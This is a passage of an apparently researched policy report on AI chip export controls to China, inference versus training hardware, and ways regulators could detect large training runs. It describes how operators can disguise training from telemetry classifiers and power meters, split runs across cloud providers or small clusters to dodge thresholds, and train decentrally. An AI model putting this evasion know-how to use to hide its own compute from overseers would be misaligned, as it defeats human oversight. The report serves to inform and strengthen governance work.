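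Minimum time per token = size of the parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 70 gigabytes and fits on either chip. The H100 needs at least 20.9 milliseconds to read all the parameters for each token, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens per second. The H20 needs at least 17.5 milliseconds and can generate about 57. At 48 tokens per second, the H100 uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic speed.

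Published comparisons roughly agree with this calculation. Before the H20 went into mass production, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put its advantage at over 20%. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the chip produces 20% more tokens per second at peak, with a 25% shorter wait between tokens when it serves few requests at once.

The H100 is much faster at reading the prompt. A prompt of 10,000 tokens requires 1.4 × 10^15 operations, which take at least 0.7 seconds on an H100 and 4.7 seconds on an H20. If the model then writes 1,000 tokens, both chips finish after about 22 seconds. The H100 finishes first if the prompt is longer, and the H20 does if the answer is longer, so the H20 suits models that write long reasoning before they answer.

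The comparison changes when a chip serves many requests in one batch. The time to read the parameters stays the same, but each additional request adds about 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic on an H100 and 0.47 milliseconds on an H20. Arithmetic starts to limit speed at about 37 requests on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Above about 44 requests, the H100 produces more tokens than the H20, and with very large batches it produces 6.7 times as many.

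Memory often fills up before a batch gets that large. The chip stores intermediate results for each conversation in a cache to avoid reprocessing the earlier text for every token. The parameters take up 70 gigabytes, which leaves 10 gigabytes for these caches on an H100 and 26 on an H20. If each conversation needed one gigabyte, the H100 could serve 10 at once and the H20 26. Reading the full memory takes about 24 milliseconds on either chip, so the H20 would produce 2.6 times as many tokens in the same time.

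This memory shortage also affects real products. Nvidia reports that the H200 can serve language models up to twice as fast as the H100, although both chips have the same arithmetic speed. The Institute for Progress explains that a 70-billion-parameter model leaves little room for caches in the H100's memory. An operator can make room by spreading the model over several chips, but then the links between the chips matter more.

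### How the limits changed

The first US rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose links it cut to 400 and 450 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware. The H800 kept the H100's peak arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek used it to train its V3 model, although the slower links made training less efficient.

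In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links. It kept the limit on arithmetic speed and added one on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area. Mondaq (2023) says the density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into a system as powerful as a restricted one. Nvidia designed the H20 for this rule. Neither limit covered memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could reduce the chip's arithmetic speed and keep its memory fast.

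In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory stacks, which Chinese chipmakers need for their own products, but it did not limit the memory inside finished Nvidia chips. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk complained that BIS had never targeted memory bandwidth despite its obvious importance for inference. The restriction may still limit inference in China by reducing the number of chips that Chinese firms can build. Without foreign memory, Huawei's AI computing output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

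The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip, apparently to help domestic manufacturers. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra.

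This became the case-by-case licence review that BIS introduced on 15 January 2026. To qualify, chips going from the United States to China must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, only just qualifies, and Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

Memory bandwidth is now one of the criteria, but the ceiling is 60% above the H20's bandwidth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* emphasises that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. However, the H200 has only 20% more memory bandwidth, so replacing H20s with H200s helps a Chinese company much more with training than with generating tokens in small batches.

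The Bureau of Industry and Security also limits the quantity exported to China. For each product, the total TPP exported there may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch, so the limit rises as American purchases grow. The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.

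Some conditions apply to models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may pass on these models' parameters to users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give military users remote access to the models. These conditions cover some inference, but BIS depends heavily on the Chinese data centre's own checks to learn who is using a model.

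Before each shipment is exported, an American laboratory must test a sample from it in the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they must first enter the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them. The tariff applies to chips within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth (Mondaq, 2026). The H200 falls within one range, and the MI325X's TPP falls within the other.

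### Where exports stand

The United States approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Few had arrived by the summer. The head of BIS told Congress on 14 July that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

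By then, Beijing was the main obstacle. In August it let in the first H200s under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US-approved allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays Reuters reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each by November, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

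The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $35,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $21 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter to 25 October. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales or the count is too high.

Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The H20 is a Hopper chip that needs a licence, so the statement covers it too. Both chips were still eligible in principle for US licences in early December.

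Even the small deliveries are useful for inference. A company with 10,000 H200s would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. At 10% utilisation, the same chips could run a model with 100 billion active parameters and produce more than 40 million answers of 10,000 tokens every day.

### Does inference strengthen or weaken the controls?

One side of the dispute holds that inference makes the total number of chips, and therefore the controls that limit it, more important. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the standard account of compute governance, made this case in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He did not expect export controls to have an immediate effect on systems trained with around 20,000 chips, because Chinese developers could still get that many. He thought the controls might matter more once those developers had to serve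 large numbers of users in China.

The arithmetic supports him. By the earlier estimate, a million 10,000-token answers a day take about 230 H100s. If 100 million people each asked for ten such answers a day, the service would need 230,000 H100s. If better results required ten times as many tokens per answer, it would need 2.3 million.

The Institute for Progress also wants to limit China's total computing power, because more of it lets models reason longer about each question and lets companies run more agents. It estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if it allowed no exports to China and nobody smuggled any. Unlimited H200 exports would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. ChinaTalk concluded that the United States should ban H20 exports, because controls designed around training had left China with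 good chips for inference.

Others argue that inference weakens controls on the best chips, because older or weaker chips are good enough for it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper for a body that advises Congress, argues that open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI in Chinese factories. The factories can then collect valuable industrial data without the latest hardware, even if the controls on training succeed. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* raises the broader concern that the shift towards inference may undermine assumptions behind compute governance.

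The Effective Altruism Forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that a chip with a quarter of the energy efficiency is still worth using for inference where electricity costs less than a quarter of the Western price. Electricity may matter less than this suggests. The Institute for Progress assumes that energy makes up 10% of the cost of a training cluster, so quadrupling energy use would add only about 30% to the total, even at Western prices. The price and supply of chips matter more, and quantity controls can affect both.

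Estimates of China's computing power mostly count arithmetic speed, so they miss much of its capacity for inference. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia had made about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. Together they have the arithmetic speed of about 218,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.7 million H100s. The limits on arithmetic speed therefore greatly reduced these chips' usefulness to China for training but did very little to slow decode.

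The limits did not rule out training either. About 194,000 H20s could match the 29,000 H100s in the example of a large training run if they reached the same utilisation. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Tencent installed some H20s in a facility used to train a large model. It also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others had ordered 1.3 million. The institute later estimated that Nvidia made 460,000 in 2025, which suggests that most of these orders went unfilled.

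Chinese companies also get computing power from other sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 million, mostly through domestic chips and chips rented abroad. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the Institute for Progress attributes 24% of China's computing power to remote access and 22% to smuggling. Both estimates cover the computing power available to Chinese companies, but neither shows how much of it serves their models.

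Huawei's chips seem closer to Nvidia's for inference than for training. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia's H200 has 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. That puts the 910C at about 3.2 terabytes per second, almost level with the H100. For training, however, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for V3 because Chinese chips were worse in quality, supply and software. DeepSeek later failed to complete a training run on Huawei's hardware, according to the Institute for Progress. Unreliable chips cause fewer problems in inference because a fault in one server need not interrupt the others.

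Inference sometimes needs fast links between chips. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and the parts needed may be on different chips, so serving these models quickly means moving data between chips for every token. Nvidia advertised its systems of 72 closely linked Blackwell chips as 30 times faster than the H200 at this work. The Institute for Progress puts the advantage at 1.7 times per dollar after adjusting for number formats, links and price, but this assumes buyers could link H200s in ways Nvidia no longer sells. Experts told the think tank that H200s in the usual groups of eight would do 2.5 to 5 times less work per dollar on typical large models. The gap largely disappears if users accept slow answers, and there is almost none for smaller models.

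Older chips can therefore serve most models, though sometimes at several times the cost. This supports the second view on whether a Chinese company can run a capable model at all. But a company still needs a great many chips to serve hundreds of millions of people, or to use much more computing power on each question. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so limits on the number of chips can still restrict such services.

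*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argued that the controls should be judged by whether China can bring enough chips together, not by these totals. This is a good argument for training, but the total is more informative for inference, because separate sites can each run their own copies of a model.

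Even a limit on the total may restrict inference less than training, depending on what the regulator counts. The November 2026 limit on rented chips is measured in TPP, so an H100 and an H200 count equally, although the H200 can generate tokens up to 43% faster. If BIS applied the same limit to H20s, a Chinese company could rent 5,067 of them instead of 757 H100s and get about eight times the memory bandwidth. BIS would have to count memory bandwidth as well to limit inference as tightly as training.

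## Can regulators see a large training run and tell what it is?

Export rules apply when somebody sells or ships a chip. A rule about training covers what the chip does afterwards, so a regulator needs a way to find large training runs and tell them from the other work AI chips do. It can observe a data centre from outside, ask the company that rents out the chips for its records, or take readings from the equipment.

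### From outside the building

Satellite images and building permits reveal large data centres. Regulators can roughly estimate how much power a site can use from its cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they consume into heat. Infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centres, according to Ansari.

An observer who knows a site's power can estimate how many chips it holds. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment take a fifth of that. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, the remaining 80 megawatts would run about 63,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could do 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP of training in 100 days. At 15%, they would do only 8 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US executive order. An outside observer can't see the utilisation and may be wrong about which chips are inside. The observer also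 can't be sure that the site was training a model, because 100 days of answering customers' questions would look much the same from above.

Ruling out a large run is easier. On the same assumptions, a site that draws one megawatt holds about 630 H100s, which would take nearly 13 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Even chips five times as efficient would take two and a half years. A regulator looking only for very large runs could skip such sites, as long as their operators do not combine them.

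This works only because the largest runs have become so big. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what fifteen H100 servers draw, and would not stand out on a university campus.

The size of a large cloud company's site also proves little about what is running there. A run with 29,000 chips would fill less than half of the 100-megawatt site in the example, and the rest could be serving customers. To learn more, a regulator needs information from inside.

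### What cloud companies already know

Companies that rent out chips keep detailed records for billing and fraud detection. According to Ansari, these records cover the type of chip, the chip-hours each customer used, the networking between the chips, their power draw and network traffic. In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, and they rated the use of these records "highly feasible".

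A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Converting a customer's bill into training compute takes one line:

Training FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and about 187 million at 15%. At full utilisation, it would still take 28 million in 16-bit arithmetic, or 14 million in 8-bit, which is twice as fast. A customer who has used fewer than 14 million H100-hours cannot have done the run on those chips. A cloud company could therefore rule out almost all its customers from their bills alone, but it would still have to find out what the few largest ones were doing.

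In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

A cloud bill identifies an account, but not necessarily who controls it. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks already carry out, would require the cloud company to establish who owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. This became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The article argues that compulsory checks and reports would have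 closed this gap. The US government would at least have learned of the arrangement, but stopping it would have required another rule against renting chips to such customers.

A customer can also be very large and still fall below a threshold written for frontier models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If they were B200s, they had almost seven times the computing power that the November 2026 export rule allows without a licence. Yet at 40% utilisation they would need about 560 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A duty to report runs of that size would not have revealed INF Tech for a year and a half, so identity checks need a much lower threshold than training reports.

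The United States came close to requiring both. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers' training runs for large models that could help with cyberattacks. Reports would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. The proposal did not become a working system. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) noted in June that US cloud companies had no binding obligation to verify their customers or pass the information to the government. The remote-access rule of November 2026 relies on such checks, but only at data centres abroad.

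Even good records can miss a large training run. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to report on it, and one that rents can divide a run among several companies. If a run of 70 million chip-hours were split evenly among ten companies, each would see only seven million, which wouldn't stand out. To detect the run, somebody would have to combine the companies' reports, and each company would have to know which of its customers were training models.

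Ansari also summarises a game-theoretic analysis by RAND, which found that KYC checks depend on data about who users are and what they intend, not on compute thresholds. RAND also suggested a technical signal, the share of a chip's instructions that consist of a multiplication followed by an addition. This share can distinguish AI from other computing but is less likely to distinguish training from inference, because both consist mostly of such operations.

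### Readings from the chips

A workload classifier is software that tells training from other computing work. Engineers run many known jobs and record each chip's power draw, memory use and similar signals, and the software learns which patterns go with which kind of job. Earlier classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but Ansari observed in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

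Rahman and Tajdari ran such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Once a second, they read nine signals that Nvidia's chips already report: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out. Reading these signals does not slow the chip down.

The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200. They count 162 different workloads, although their table adds up to 149. Of the runs, 867 were training, and nearly half of those were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

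The classifier used 30 seconds of readings at a time and was right in 98.2% of cases. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work as training. It made no mistakes on undisguised jobs running on chip models in its training data. Training is detectable partly because it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and therefore more energy. An operator can reduce this difference only by training more slowly.

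In each of five rounds, the researchers designed ways to hide training from the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on them. They also tested it on each family of disguises after training it without that family. It averaged 95.2% on these unseen families, or 92.2% when the average included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. With those disguises, detection ranged from 43% to 87%.

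After the researchers retrained the classifier on a particular disguise, it caught every case, so whoever moved last had the advantage. A regulator would need to keep its classifier secret and continue updating it, which it could not do with a fixed test written into law.

Larger training runs may be easier for a regulator to identify, because chips that train together exchange data in recognisable ways. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised multi-chip training, even when it had not seen the disguise before. But the largest jobs in the study used eight chips, compared with 29,000 in the example of a large training run, so nobody can be sure that this holds for a frontier run.

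Results also carried over poorly between consumer cards and data-centre chips. A classifier trained on one model of consumer card often misclassified more than half of the readings from a data-centre chip. This matters little to a regulator with varied examples, because a classifier trained on eight chip models scored above 99% on the ninth. However, all nine came from Nvidia, so the study did not test Google's or Huawei's chips.

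An error rate of 3.1% could also mean that most flags are wrong, if secret training is rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 servers were secretly training. If the study's figures held for each server, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 30 that were doing something else, so three out of four flags would be wrong. A monitor could reduce errors by combining readings over many hours, but some legitimate jobs may resemble training for as long as they run.

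The most serious condition is that the readings must be genuine. This is easier to meet in a rented data centre, because the customer normally controls only its own programs, while the cloud company controls the machines and can read the signals directly. An operator that owns its chips can make the software report false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such an operator would require chips with a protected way to read the signals and a secret key to sign them, as well as monitoring software that is protected against replacement.

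### A meter the operator does not control

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a power meter, owned and sealed by the regulator, on the data centre's supply cable. Placing the meter outside the computer avoids the problem of trust.

The method relies on the rhythm of training. The chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. Power draw falls by some 30% during each exchange, so the whole site's consumption rises and falls with each cycle. Inference has no such steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length.

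The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, which makes a test for one fixed frequency unreliable. In the researchers' simulations, such a test caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately. Their detector splits five minutes of readings into short overlapping pieces and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute recordings without a large training run.

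The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An electricity meter that reports every 15 minutes would be useless, because each reading would average hundreds of cycles together.

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one approach concealed a large share of the recordings, hiding 73% of them in its most effective form. But a test that accumulated evidence over a full day still caught 87% of these runs. It raised three false alarms across 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

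This form of disguise also required 93% more compute to reach the same result in an experiment with a small language model of 30 million parameters. If the same increase applied to the run in the earlier example, it would need about 56,000 H100s instead of 29,000, and its power draw would rise from 37 to 71 megawatts, which would make the site easier to see from outside. A government determined to train in secret might still accept the need for extra compute, and nobody has measured how much a large model would require.

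These results come almost entirely from simulation. The model of training rests on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real readings. Their detector recognises a rhythm rather than training itself, so servers that process large batches of prompts on a schedule could also set it off. The simulation does not cover energy storage between the chips and the meter, which could flatten the signal. The researchers are planning a trial at a working data centre.

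In separate work described by Kimpson and colleagues, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Disguising the work reduced its speed by between 28% and 69%. The evidence comes from real hardware, but a regulator would need far closer access to use this method, because the probe sits on the individual chip's cable.

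### Would monitoring reveal private data?

Cloud customers often keep sensitive data on the machines they rent, including medical records, business plans and unreleased models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, in which the chip processes data inside a protected area that even the cloud company cannot read.

Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025) examines what the US Constitution would allow the government to demand from these companies. Lu accepts that they may have to report objective figures, such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long. She objects to rules that require them to read customers' data or judge what a customer's model could do.

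A company may normally inspect its own systems. But Lu argues that a court could treat it as an agent of the government, bound by the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, if it monitored customers only because the government told it to. In her view, customers who encrypt their data have a stronger claim to privacy than those who leave it readable. She also argues that an order to write software that breaks the encryption would probably be compelled speech under the First Amendment, since US courts can treat code as a form of expression.

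The draft rule of January 2024 covered models that could help with cyberattacks, but it did not explain how a cloud company would recognise such a model. The company might have had to inspect its customers' models, which the customers may have encrypted.

Defenders of monitoring reply that physical signals reveal no content. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs the chip's temperature and power draw, but not the model, the training data or the prompts. A meter on the supply cable reveals even less about any one customer because it measures the whole site.

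This answers much of Lu's objection, but the answer weakens as the signals become more detailed. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier researchers who worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A developer would regard that structure as a trade secret. One reading per second reveals much less than ten million do, so a regulator that wants to protect privacy has a reason to choose the coarser instrument, even if that means losing some accuracy.

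Using a classifier to detect training also leaves two legal questions open. It is unclear how Lu's distinction applies to an estimate that a customer is "probably training", which is less objective than a count of chip-hours. Cloud companies also have less business reason to run a training detector than to count chip-hours, which they already do for billing, so a customer could more easily argue that the company was searching on the government's behalf.

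Relying on physical signals also limits which rules a government can enforce. The signals can help enforce a rule about the amount of training, but somebody has to test the model to learn whether it could help someone make a weapon.

### When training looks like inference

Some proposals would restrict the training of new models while letting operators run existing ones freely. This is appealing because it would stop the risky work and let the public keep its chatbots, but reinforcement learning makes such a rule hard to write.

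During reinforcement learning, the model generates practice answers, which is inference. By the earlier estimate, this takes between 57% and 73% of the chips' time, so a developer with 10,000 chips could have 5,700 to 7,300 of them running only inference at any moment. If those chips were in a separate building, a classifier could correctly label their work "inference", and an inspector who counted only the remaining chips as training would miss more than half of the operation.

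The published tests provide little evidence about whether regulators could detect reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari do not include it among the kinds of training listed in their main text, and Kimpson and colleagues simulate training, fine-tuning and inference. The classifier or detector in both studies looks for parameter updates, so it could probably recognise the part of a reinforcement learning run that updates the model, but it isn't designed to flag the servers that generate the answers.

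Network traffic might reveal the connection. The servers that write practice answers keep receiving fresh copies of the parameters, at 200 gigabytes each for a model with 100 billion parameters, while an ordinary chatbot server can keep the same model for weeks. Repeated transfers of that size would justify an inspection but would not prove anything, since a company might have good reasons to change models often. A developer could also make the transfers smaller by sending only the parts of the model that had changed.

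A regulator could instead count generating the practice answers as training, wherever the developer does it. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to synthetic data. But the rule would depend on how the answers are used afterwards, which chip readings can't show. The inspector would need the developer's records and a way to check them.

### What full monitoring would take

An international agreement to limit training would need much more than a good classifier. Inspectors would have to confirm that operators had described their work accurately, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres were doing nothing else on a large scale, and that no undeclared ones existed. Satellite and infrared images help find undeclared sites, and power meters and classifiers help find undeclared work at known ones. None of these tools can show what data a declared run used or what the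 resulting model can do.

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that governments verify compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite his paper among the proposals for chips that log their activity for inspectors to analyse later. Baker and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 to six layers of verification. Rahman and Tajdari place their classifier in the layer of monitoring built into the chips. Other evidence would come from devices that record the traffic between chips, from interviews with staff and from whistleblowers. An operator who falsified the chips' readings would still have to get past all the other layers.

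The most direct evidence would be a counter in each chip that records how many operations it has performed. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip could each reduce an allowance as the chip works and stop it when the allowance runs out. According to the proposal, 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.
- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure could check everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. Engineers could protect a single enclosure more easily, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
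- Chipmakers could adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. This would be the cheapest option and the easiest to defeat, because engineers designed those counters for finding faults and not for resisting the chip's owner.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Until then, inspectors would need other methods for the millions of chips that companies already own. Ansari also argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector could find, as in nuclear inspections.

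The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation, where Rahman also works, that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) summarises an agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and monitor its use. The agreement would restrict or ban training above set amounts of compute but permit inference, so inspectors would have to be able to tell the two apart.

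Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and draw about 20 kilowatts. At 40% utilisation they would need about 500 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A limit this low would bring universities, hospitals and many ordinary companies under international monitoring, a far larger task than watching a few dozen giant data centres. The limit would still leave some powerful uses unregistered, because two such servers can run a copy of a trillion-parameter model.

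MIRI's post praises the agreement as thorough but says it gave too little attention to the possibility of evading it by training across many clusters, each small enough to escape registration. To match the 29,000 chips in the earlier example, a developer would need about 1,800 clusters of 16 H100s and a training method that works over the links between them.

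## Can a frontier training run be spread over many small sites?

With ordinary training methods, 1,800 scattered clusters would spend most of their time waiting for one another's results. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that need far less communication, and several small groups have used them to train language models over the internet. The largest of these runs used about a thousandth of the compute that went into Grok 4.

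### One owner or many

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse in policy debates. Many writers call both decentralised. In distributed training, one company splits a run over several large data centres and coordinates the work. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines over the ordinary internet, and nobody is fully in charge.

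Companies already split training runs between data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. One reason is that enough electricity is easier to find across several sites than at one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a 10-gigawatt example.

Another reason is reliability, because in ordinary training one failed chip can stall all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, simulates a run on 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. The simulated system did useful work 40% of the time when it ran as a single unit that dropped broken chips and carried on, and 86% of the time when it was split into 16 groups that did not wait for one another. Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a real 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links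 of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Sending that model once over such a link takes 38 to 96 seconds at two bytes per parameter, far too slow to do after every batch.

Compute governance depends on a regulator being able to detect a large training run, count its compute and, if necessary, shut it down. Distributed training mainly affects detection. Each site is smaller than one combined site would be, and an outside observer can't tell which sites are training the same model. But the company knows how much compute the run uses in total, and a government can order it to report that figure or stop the run.

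Decentralised training weakens all three assumptions. The sites may be too small to notice, no participant needs to know how much compute the whole run uses, and there may be no company to receive the order. Kryś and colleagues also warn that low-communication methods make it easier to divide a run among cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. They call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports.

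### Training with less communication

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek V3 to illustrate the problem. The model has 671 billion parameters and went through about 235,000 rounds of updates. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, exchanging one round of updates at 32 bits per parameter would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

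DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces how often the sites communicate. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text. It then trains alone for a set number of steps. Afterwards the sites compare how far each parameter has moved from the common starting point, average those movements and apply the result to the shared model:

New shared parameters = old shared parameters + step size × average movement

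All the sites then resume training from the new version. The method also carries over part of the updates from previous rounds, which produces better models than averaging alone.

The researchers found that sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with little loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, that would cut 5,000 years to ten. Sending four bits per parameter instead of 32 would cut this further, to about 15 months. Later versions of DiLoCo also let the chips keep calculating while the data travels.

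The longer the sites train separately, the more their copies of the model diverge, and averaging then loses some of what each has learned. More sites make this worse. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a centralised one. Nobody has tested the method on nearly that many sites, so the sixfold figure is a rough guess.

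With DiLoCo, every site must have enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research, a start-up, instead splits the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. The machines must communicate constantly, but they spend a smaller share of their time waiting as models grow, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent and roughly quadruples the arithmetic. Pluralis also compresses the intermediate results about a hundredfold.

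### The record so far

The FLOP figures in this table are based on the rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The last column compares each run with Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

| Run | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens | FLOP | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 |
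| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 760,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. The groups trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging results. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that cut the exchange to 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of work, although its model was seven times larger. Participants in that run shared updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold.

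At least 70 participants contributed to training Covenant-72B through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for computing work. On average, about 17 contributed at a time. The sites were small and anyone could join, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are specialized data-center chips.

Covenant-72B is respectable for its size. Lidin and colleagues report that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way in 2023 on nearly twice as many tokens. Consilience 40B scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four options. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the research newsletter Import AI, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

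Parameter counts can make these projects look bigger than they are. Cruz claims in *Orion-100B* that the model's training run was the largest over the open internet. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Covenant-72B used about 700 times as much compute. Orion-100B trained for about two days on 48 older A100 chips before its developer stopped the run to save money.

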